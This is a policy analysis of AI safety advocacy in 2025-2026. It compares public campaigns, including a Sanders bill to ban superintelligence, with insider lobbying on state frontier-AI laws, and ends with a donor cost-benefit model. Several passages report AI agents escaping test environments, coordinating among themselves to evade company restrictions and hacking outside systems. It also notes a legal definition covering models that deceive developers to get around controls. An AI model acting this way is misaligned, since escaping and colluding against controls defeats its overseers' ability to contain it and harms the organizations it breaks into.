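| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

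The last two rows would require every Democrat to stay in support, and more than one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote against Trump. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". A ban has no realistic chance of becoming law over his opposition before January 2029.

It isn't clear that all the Democrats would vote for one either. The bill comes from the party's progressive wing. Two governors whom the Los Angeles Times names as possible 2028 presidential candidates have chosen milder measures. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement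 with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A Democratic leadership that needs the votes of four Republican senators will probably start with something closer to these proposals.

The new majority can do a lot without a new AI law. Its committee chairs can order OpenAI to hand over its records of the July breach and question executives under oath. The Senate can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Congress also has to fund the government, and could bar the Justice Department from using that money to sue states over their AI laws. Trump could veto the spending bill too, but he would then risk a government shutdown over a fairly obscure clause. Opponents of the MX missile had similar leverage in the 1980s whenever Reagan needed money. The spending restriction would protect state rules but would not stop a training run.

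Congress has done little about superintelligence since the election, in part because the outgoing Republican majority holds office until January. The December permitting law concerns energy projects and data centers. The cross-party AI caucus and Trahan's bill are preparations for the next Congress.

### Votes on data centers

Where AI did help Democratic candidates, the issue was mostly data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers shaped important races, and that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

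Some communities also voted on AI directly. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Gardner (2026) counts those results among the reasons the election matters for AI policy. Opponents of data centers appear to have won almost all the local measures, though the exact number is uncertain because two tallies are in circulation, 40 of 41 and 46 of 47.

Unlike a poll, such a measure can stop a company from building there. But the company can still build elsewhere and train a frontier model in a county that never voted. Enough local refusals would make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would slow AI development somewhat, whether the product is a frontier model, hospital software or a video generator.

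### The July breach as a rival cause

When Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited what AI systems had done that summer as the reason for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. According to MeriTalk, the agents reached four services besides Hugging Face. In similar incidents, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organizations from test environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access.

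The other reason Sanders's office gave was that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards but, in the office's view, had done nothing serious to keep that promise. The office did not mention the October statement, PauseAI or any protest.

That silence is some evidence against the campaigns' influence, though not much, because politicians prefer to present a bill as their own response to events. Six months earlier, by contrast, Sanders had cited the campaigns in a bill. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. Its opening cites the Future of Life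 Institute's 2023 pause letter and October 2025 statement, along with warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. The press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also quotes the pause letter.

This is the best documentary evidence that the open letters reached Congress, and it predates the breach by more than three months. Sanders, or whoever drafted his bill, found the letters useful as support, but they may not have changed his mind. He might have wanted to restrict data centers anyway and looked for respectable names to cite.

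Between March and September, Sanders moved from proposing to halt data centers to proposing a ban on superintelligence. The breach explains the timing of that move better than anything the campaigns did in the same months. It explains the content less well, because other legislators who followed the same news proposed much less. On the day Sanders announced his proposal, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that their bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Earlier versions of a ban were available to draw on mainly because campaigners had spent a year arguing for one.

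Sanders was always likely to take a harder line than Gottheimer. In June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. The idea of superintelligence had also reached Congress before the October statement. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced three weeks earlier, would have had the government assess artificial superintelligence and consider even nationalization in the worst cases. Without the campaigns, Sanders would probably still have introduced a tough AI bill in autumn 2026, but it might well have concentrated on jobs, taxes and data centers, with a licensing scheme instead of a ban.

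The breach also makes it harder to tell whether the campaigns increased political interest. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups doubled after the breach and rose again after Coxon's warning in September, so the campaigns grew at the same time as political interest. Because both were reacting to the same news, they would have risen together even if neither had affected the other.

### Why did company leaders change their tone?

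In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that frontier AI should be developed more slowly. He had more support from other industry leaders than he would have had a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times lists him, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies and often disagree, as industry leaders at odds with Trump over calls for more government oversight.

The change had started well before the breach. Sanders's office collected several examples in March. Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Hassabis supported a collective pause in January, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier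 development, and warned about recursive self-improvement.

The July breach therefore cannot explain why they began to talk this way, though it probably explains why they became more insistent. Protest may have prompted the earlier remarks. Reichstadter and Trazzi had held their hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind four months before Hassabis spoke, and a conditional pause is what Trazzi's group demands. But the companies didn't respond to the strikers, and Hassabis was answering a journalist. Amodei and Hassabis had also both signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the fear was not new to them.

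Anthropic gives a technical reason, recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI gave much the same one when it endorsed its employees' letter in July. Neither said that the public had persuaded it. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to like a slowdown that binds everyone, because it would save money and keep the current leaders ahead. Most of these statements would probably have come out at about the same time without any marches or petitions. The campaigns may have made them safer to make, because a chief executive who talks about a pause sounds less eccentric to investors after thousands of scientists have asked for one.

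The companies also had some influence on the politicians in this case. Sanders cited the executives' remarks in arguing for his data center bill, and their companies' broken promises in arguing for his ban. An executive who publicly says he would like to slow down gives a senator a better argument than a protester can, because it is hard to accuse the executive of not understanding the technology.

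### What would the elections have looked like without them?

The Democrats would almost certainly have won both houses in the midterms even if nobody had campaigned against superintelligence. The president's party usually loses seats, and in exit polls voters were far more concerned about corruption and the cost of living than about AI.

The data center votes are more closely connected to AI, but they have little to do with the pause movement. Most opponents were concerned about their electricity bills without any prompting from activists. The Associated Press and its polling partners at the University of Chicago found that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year. In August 2026, Irreplaceable set out to use anger that already existed. Workers also feared losing their jobs before that fear became the main theme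 of some of the October walkouts.

The White House's own shift is harder to attribute to the campaigns. Trump signed his order on voluntary testing on 2 June, before the breach, so the runaway agents cannot have caused it. Bannon, who had signed the October statement, and other allies sent Trump a letter in May that could have strengthened the officials who wanted mandatory testing. But those officials also had their own security reasons, and the final order gave Bannon's group much less than it had requested. At most, the coalition may have helped to keep an argument going inside the administration.

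September's accord and the letter from ten House members of both parties are much easier to connect with the breach and the public alarm that followed it. The members asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that they cited agents escaping from controlled environments.

On this evidence, the campaigns probably changed what some politicians asked for more than how many of them cared. They had publicized the idea of a ban on superintelligence before most legislators had thought about the subject, so it was available when legislators looked for something to propose in response to the news. That is a smaller achievement than causing the change in politics, and it rests heavily on one senator.

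### Can a left-right coalition survive a Sanders bill?

Both Bannon and Susan Rice signed the October statement. A year later, two progressives are the lead sponsors of the most prominent attempt to write the demand into law. Republican legislators who support it would be siding with Sanders against Trump, and opponents in their next primary would probably use that against them.

Left and right are still cooperating. Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington that Bannon also attended, and Axios notes that the two are allied on data centers. But Bannon asked Trump for testing and approval rather than a permanent ban, and he has no vote in Congress. Fewer Republicans have publicly supported stricter proposals, though members of both parties have backed the milder ones: Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory tests, Gottheimer and Lawler's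 voluntary guidelines, and the ten House members' call for speed.

Sanders tried to reach Republicans by invoking Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative" who, he said, was still smart enough to negotiate with Gorbachev. He thought Americans could do the same with China. The comparison leaves out Reagan's military build-up and the years in which he resisted arms control, but it is sensible politics. Steinhauser made a similar case to conservatives in the Washington Examiner three weeks before the bill appeared, asking Trump and Xi for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, which a Republican can support without voting against the president.

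Republican politicians are more of an obstacle than Republican voters, 54 percent of whom say AI is developing too fast. The election may have removed some of the politicians who would have listened. A party that loses many seats usually loses them in competitive districts, where its members have the most reason to work with the other side. Those who remain tend to have safer seats and worry more about a primary challenger, whom Trump may endorse. It will be hard to find 11 senators and 31 representatives among them who would vote to override his veto.

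Campaigners who stay out of party politics can still work with both parties, and it may even help them that Sanders did not credit them in September. Endorsing his bill will make working with both parties harder. If the House passes a ban in 2027 with only Democratic votes, Trump or the Senate will have to stop it, and the sponsors can campaign on that in 2028. But nearly every House Republican will also have voted on the record against limiting superintelligence, and politicians don't like to reverse recorded votes.

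## What did insider policy work achieve in the same period?

Insider policy work produced more legislation in these two years than the street campaigns did. Governors in California, New York and Illinois signed five bills on advanced AI between September 2025 and late 2026, after the Senate refused in July 2025 to block such state laws. The five laws mostly concern safety plans, accident reports and auditors, and none limits what a company may train. They are much closer to Biden's reporting requirement than to a ban.

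### How insiders work

Insider work often starts with a briefing. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* describes a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way. A few months later she heard that he had taken it seriously. Their conversation is part of the history of SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

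After the briefing, advocacy groups help write the bill. They offer legislators draft text, answer official requests for comment with proposed wording, and ask companies which clauses they would fight. Some groups also help technical experts get jobs in legislators' offices and agencies, where they see drafts before outsiders do. Insiders have used the same methods on chip export controls and defense bills.

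Insider policy work is easier in California than in most states because organizations can cosponsor a bill. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode at 15, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that cosponsors are present for many of the negotiations. Encode started in 2020 as a network of student volunteers. The volunteers could get a lot of people to call a member of Congress, but Revanur concluded that the calls rarely produced the results the group wanted, and Encode became a professional lobbying organization.

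### How one clause got into California law

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047, and Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. One clause concerns models that a company uses internally. A developer may use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before the public can use it, and a rule that applied only at release would miss that period.

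An earlier version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from such models. According to Revanur, industry lobbyists wanted to remove this requirement and Encode negotiated hard to keep it. The amendments of 5 September 2025 were a compromise. Developers no longer had to publish the assessments, but had to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The office keeps the summaries confidential. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

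The committee's analysis confirms the compromise, but the claim that Encode saved the clause comes from Encode. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that when Wiener's staff were asked who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson replied that they were unable to answer.

The clause may also do less than its supporters hoped. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which is the kind of situation the clause was meant for. But SB 53 requires a prompt report only for a "critical safety incident", which covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The breach apparently injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI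 could have argued that the breach met neither description.

### What the three frontier laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies in 2025: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state sets no standard for the plan, so a company can comply by following a modest one.

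New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. IAPP's *The new frontier* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describe the main differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone could be seriously hurt (May 2026 version) |
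| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for employees in safety roles | None | Yes, with regular reports to directors |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Companies can't avoid these laws by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which includes nearly every major frontier company in the world.

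California legislators weakened Wiener's bill in its last weeks. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top group. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. A company that discovers the theft of a model's weights now has to report it only if someone is hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Legislators did strengthen one provision by lowering the casualty threshold for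 a catastrophe from 100 people to 50.

Wiener's communications director said the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics took part in the discussions behind these changes. Anthropic gave technical help and endorsed the bill, and Meta called the signed law "a positive step". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. The law provides something close to part of what OpenAI asked for, because it lets the state designate federal rules for this purpose. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill.

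New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to substitute California's text or veto the bill. New York governors can get a bill rewritten through "chapter amendments", signing it after legislators promise to pass a second bill that changes it.

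According to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Hochul's proposal dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the detailed safety standards and the duty to report incidents. The American Prospect noted that technology interests who favored her wording had recently held fundraisers for her. Legislators then won back some of what she had cut, according to City & State New York (2025). This evidently included incident reporting, since Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) describes a 72-hour deadline in the version she agreed to. Legislators did not win back the ban.

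Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen and state representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315, which came out of closed-door talks in spring 2026. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each hired lobbyists in the state capital. Edly-Allen had first sponsored a tougher bill that also required plans to protect children from chatbots. She dropped it for SB 315 because of the "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks. Anthropic had also supported the tougher bill, so the objections to it must have come from others.

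The audit clause survived, though California and New York had both dropped theirs. Opponents argued that nobody was qualified to do the audits. Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, said in a report by Cities 92.9 that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do it, and he kept the clause. Legislators gave companies an extra year, until 2028, and clarified who counts as qualified after hearing from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

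An auditor will have to say whether the company substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The audit mostly checks whether the company follows its own plan. An auditor who thinks the plan is reckless can recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but cannot stop a release.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills in 2026, both addressing the shortage of qualified auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. The scheme is voluntary, so companies don't have to hire an auditor. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it.

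SB 813 also shows that a successful request may achieve little. The July draft created a seven-member commission, with five members chosen by the governor. Encode wrote that the legislature should appoint a meaningful share, and the bill's author agreed to give each house one seat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). But at the signing, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* described a framework run by an existing state agency and did not mention a commission, so the commission may never have been created.

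### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

These laws depended on an earlier fight in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause for the Senate so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

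The vote total overstates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the clause, they needed only four Republicans. Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley, had already objected. Cruz therefore needed Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and two days before the vote she accepted a compromise that limited the clause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She withdrew within about a day. The clause was then going to lose, so senators had little reason to defend it, and Cruz voted to remove it too.

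Private lobbying probably mattered most for Blackburn's decision. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress, and lawyers for child safety groups and musicians could explain why the exceptions in the compromise might not protect them. When she withdrew, Blackburn said that the clause could let big technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Revanur describes almost the same coalition of mothers whose children died after using AI companions, singers in Nashville, and conservatives who put family first. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation have helped hold it together against later attempts at preemption, partly through Encode's monthly calls for hundreds of allies.

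The public's contribution is harder to measure, because there is no public count of the calls senators received that week and no senator has said that calls decided the matter. The House had passed the clause with so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards she had not known it was there. By the end of June, Steve Bannon was attacking it on his show, and Republicans who supported it could expect trouble from their own voters. Most likely, public anger made the clause dangerous to support, and the insiders gave Blackburn specific reasons to reject a deal she had already accepted. Without the insiders, the five-year version would have had a good chance of passing.

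The coalition succeeded in blocking Cruz's clause. Revanur herself says that people with very different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a proposal. Blackburn's reasons did not include superintelligence, and most of the coalition had joined to protect other things. But the vote mattered a lot to people who do worry about superintelligence. The frontier bills under consideration that month included SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Republican bill in Michigan with third-party audits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If Cruz's clause had become law, a state that passed one of these bills would have put its broadband money at risk.

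### CAISI's testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal testing team, kept the relationships it had formed under Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the team examine major models before and after release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

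CAISI's work with AI companies is useful, and it needs skilled technical staff whom the companies trust. But a company can stop cooperating, and CAISI cannot delay a release or fine anyone. The June 2026 order on frontier models left the federal arrangement voluntary, as Crowell & Moring note.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would change this. It would establish the center in law and have it license independent auditors. Large developers would have to retain an auditor twice a year and give it unredacted records. The draft uses the same term for these auditors as SB 813, "independent verification organizations". A concept that insiders promoted in California had therefore reached a bipartisan federal proposal, though only as a discussion draft.

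### Did the insiders ask for too little?

Critics of insider work can point to almost every negotiation above. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, while SB 53 requires a published plan. New York's ban on dangerous releases was dropped. A source quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's rewrite would make it the ceiling. Critics worry that every weak law gives the next governor, and eventually Congress, an easy text to copy.

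Revanur answers that the standard has kept rising. Illinois passed the audit requirement that California had dropped, and she thinks legislators there felt safer because California's had gone first. She also says that opponents of preemption will accept a federal law only if it is stronger than the state laws it replaces, so even a modest state law increases what a federal deal must include. Illinois is good evidence for her first point, but New York is evidence against it, since California's law gave Hochul a weaker text to demand. Not all insiders defend SB 53 as sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, published a paper titled *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

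In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a frontier AI company, publicly called for regulators to be able to block the release of a frontier model that failed safety tests. Illinois's law, signed a month later, does not give regulators that power, so on this point safety advocates had obtained less than he was asking for.

Another complaint about insider policy work is that it is too close to the companies. Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so its support partly rewarded a weaker bill. OpenAI backs near-identical state laws as a route to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies save money when the rules match, and each state that adopts the shared text has less reason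 to write a stricter one.

Encode's dealings with OpenAI show how the relationship can affect what advocates say. In 2025, while SB 53 was in final negotiations, a sheriff's deputy served OpenAI's subpoena on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Encode had supported a legal challenge to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation. Encode made the episode public, but Revanur also wrote that OpenAI "wants to be a force for good" and that people criticize it disproportionately. When her interviewer suggested that she had been intimidated, Revanur replied that she wanted the incident known but would be dealing with OpenAI's lobbyists on every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. She feels OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill proved her right.

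A group that needs a company's cooperation next year has a reason to soften its criticism now, and outsiders can't tell how much it holds back. Access can also fail without warning. Revanur admits that a group may do everything well and still get "clobbered by industry", whose lobbyists have known the legislators for ten or fifteen years.

### What would have happened without them?

The Hugging Face breach makes it harder to attribute the Sanders bill to the campaigns. The breach can't explain the three frontier laws, because Illinois's governor signed the last of them five days before it began. But those laws also have possible causes other than the campaigns.

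California might well have passed some transparency law without Encode. Newsom had convened a panel of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and its June 2025 report recommended most of what became SB 53. The largest companies had already promised to do much of it, and new reasoning models had made legislators nervous. Revanur accepts all of this but says that the panel existed only because SB 1047, which Encode also cosponsored, had forced Newsom to address the issue. The timing supports her, since he set up the panel in the same month as the veto. So insiders probably deserve credit for California having a frontier law as early as 2025, and for details such as the clause on internal use, but less for the law's general shape.

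In Illinois, legislators had filed nearly four dozen AI bills before the Senate's hearings, so something would have passed. The audit clause is the part insiders most likely secured, because a legislature that only copied other states' laws would have left it out, but the companies' support may have mattered more. OpenAI had resisted audits during the fight over SB 53 and accepted them eight months later. Revanur suggests three reasons: its own employees had begun to object to its politics, outside groups had kept up the pressure, and executives had realized that hostility to all regulation was failing as the public grew angrier. The first two have little to do with meetings in Springfield, and the third is partly about public anger.

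It is even harder to say whether any of this has made AI safer. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents got loose, but it did not prevent the breach or clearly require OpenAI to report it. Revanur thinks the main gain is that a few well-funded states are building offices that could act quickly if Washington does not. She doesn't base her case on the safety plans, which many companies were already writing. The new offices still need staff who understand the reports, and she worries that states lack the federal government's expertise and secure systems. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists almost no incidents after a year like 2026, the definition of an incident is too narrow.

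## When is public pressure a better use of effort than insider work?

A donor with a million dollars to give needs to know what that money would add to each approach, and people with the same view of the danger disagree about this. Past results don't settle the question. Insiders won five state laws that don't restrict training runs, and campaigners have a bill that can't realistically pass before 2029.

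### Who wants the effort to go where

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, left a research job to campaign for a moratorium because she thought people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy. Elmore (2023) had seen the same attitude in animal welfare. The Humane League got companies to give farm animals bigger cages, but she thought few people appreciated how much its success depended on more vocal groups such as Direct Action Everywhere. In her view, even someone who wants only modest rules on AI has a reason to fund the people demanding a pause.

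*Summary*, a forum post about an older interview with Max Tegmark, reports his belief that enough public pressure would make every country realize that an out-of-control model is bad for all of them. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour make ControlAI's case that most lawmakers and voters have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. They want to inform both groups at once because they think a government will accept the downsides of a ban only if the pressure seems to come from everywhere.

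The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also divides its work. Its communications staff warn the public, and its governance team prepares what MIRI (2025) calls "shovel-ready packages" for politicians who are already worried.

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel gives the fullest defense of insider work. He co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and says 70 percent of its work is private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. He used to arrive at meetings with urgent talking points and deliver them regardless, a style he calls "the bazooka". Now he finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the risks Charbel cares about, and by then they trust each other.

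Charbel doesn't want everyone to work this way. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he says that policymakers' beliefs and public pressure both matter. His main complaint is that American AI safety groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes another option for insiders. They can accept officials' lack of interest and design proposals that also serve a goal the officials already have. One example is testing whether models can be used in cyberattacks, which the Trump administration wants for its own reasons.

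### What funders pay for

Funders often prefer research because its worst likely outcome is wasted effort, while advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel reports this reasoning and replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. That reply is too quick, because a somewhat partisan issue can become much more partisan. He argues more convincingly that repetition is useful. Funders tend to see a second group with the same message as redundant, but a busy official may need to hear it from several independent people before taking it seriously.

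Some funders object to the politics of public campaigns. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore said that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would not fund her group "for political reasons", though this is her account, not the funder's. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, once gave money to the Future of Life Institute but has distanced himself from its campaigns. He fears that big political campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

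The street groups therefore have small budgets. PauseAI US raised $100,000 in one fundraiser and said it covered more than a third of 2025, which implies an annual budget below $300,000. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness. When the British branch published its yearly review, it had funding only through June 2026, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* put the immediate gap at £25,000.

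MIRI is much richer. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from its December fundraiser, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. So at least one large donor is willing to support a group that openly wants to halt superintelligence.

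### A simple model

Suppose a donor can spend the same sum on either approach. The value of insider effort is

a × d × v,

where a is the chance that officials listen, d the chance that listening changes their decision, and v the worth of the change. The value of public effort is

s × r × w,

where s is the chance of raising salience enough, r the chance that this yields a rule, and w the worth of that rule.

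These numbers are invented and only show how the comparison works. Let d = 0.1, v = 1, s = 0.02, r = 0.2 and w = 5. The public campaign is unlikely to succeed, but the rule it seeks is worth five times as much as the insiders' change. Public effort is then worth 0.02 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.02, and insider effort is worth a × 0.1, so public effort is worth more when a is below 0.2.

| Invented case | Insider effort | Public effort |
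|---|---|---|
| Officials often listen (a = 0.3) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Break-even (a = 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Officials rarely listen (a = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Officials rarely listen, and nobody has drafted a workable rule (a = 0.1, r = 0.05) | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Much of the disagreement among advocates is about v and w. MIRI expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, so it places very little value on a law on incident reports and almost all of it on a ban. With w = 50, public effort is worth 0.2 in the first three cases, more than insiders could achieve even if officials always listened. Buterin might make w negative if he thought the rule would come with an authoritarian government.

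In estimates published by ControlAI, Miotti and colleagues give themselves about a 10 percent chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with a budget of $50 million a year, and about a 30 percent chance with $500 million. On average, each million dollars a year would add 0.2 percentage points up to $50 million, and about 0.04 from there to $500 million. A donor who believed these estimates should be much keener to provide the first $50 million than the rest.

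ControlAI says the probabilities in its plan to ban superintelligence are mostly gut feeling. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the forum version of the plan, called them enormous overestimates and asked for a forecasting record. The plan depends on six conditions, from keeping a good internal culture during rapid growth to securing a ban strong enough to deter countries that refuse to join. If the conditions were independent, each would need an average probability of 68 percent for the plan to have a 10 percent chance overall. One condition is that extinction from superintelligence becomes a top-ten issue for Americans. AI as a whole ranked eleventh in Pew's list of issues before the midterms, and much of that concern was about data centers.

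ControlAI would spend about $16 million a year on advertisements, enough by its most cautious estimate to show every American adult about three of them. It also thinks a person needs to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so it would have to concentrate on about a third of adults, or on a few states. It hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year, about 2 percent of whom would respond to any one appeal. That is 40,000 messages, or roughly 90 for each House district. A congressional office would notice that many, but they probably wouldn't frighten its member.

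A broader message could reach more people, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates may have to give up some control of their narrative to benefit from public energy. In the model, broadening the message raises s and lowers w. If a campaign doubled s to 0.04 by talking about jobs and electric bills, but the resulting rule was worth 2 instead of 5, the value of public effort would fall from 0.02 to 0.016. ControlAI refuses to make this trade and talks only about extinction.

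### What does a closed White House change?

The value of a differs for each demand and each office, which complicates the usual argument for going public, that a has fallen. In September 2026, a was close to zero for a slowdown at the White House, noticeably higher there for tests of national security risks, and higher still in Sacramento or Springfield. An insider who cannot reach the president can sometimes reach a governor, but v is smaller at the state level because no state can negotiate with China.

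A hostile president also lowers r. He can veto the bill that a successful public campaign produces, or appoint people who enforce it weakly. If a and r both fell by half from the starting case, insider effort and public effort would each be worth 0.01, and the donor would have no new reason to prefer either. Officials' refusal to hear insiders favors public effort mainly when voters can replace those officials, so this argument for public effort was stronger before the midterms and will be strong again in 2028.

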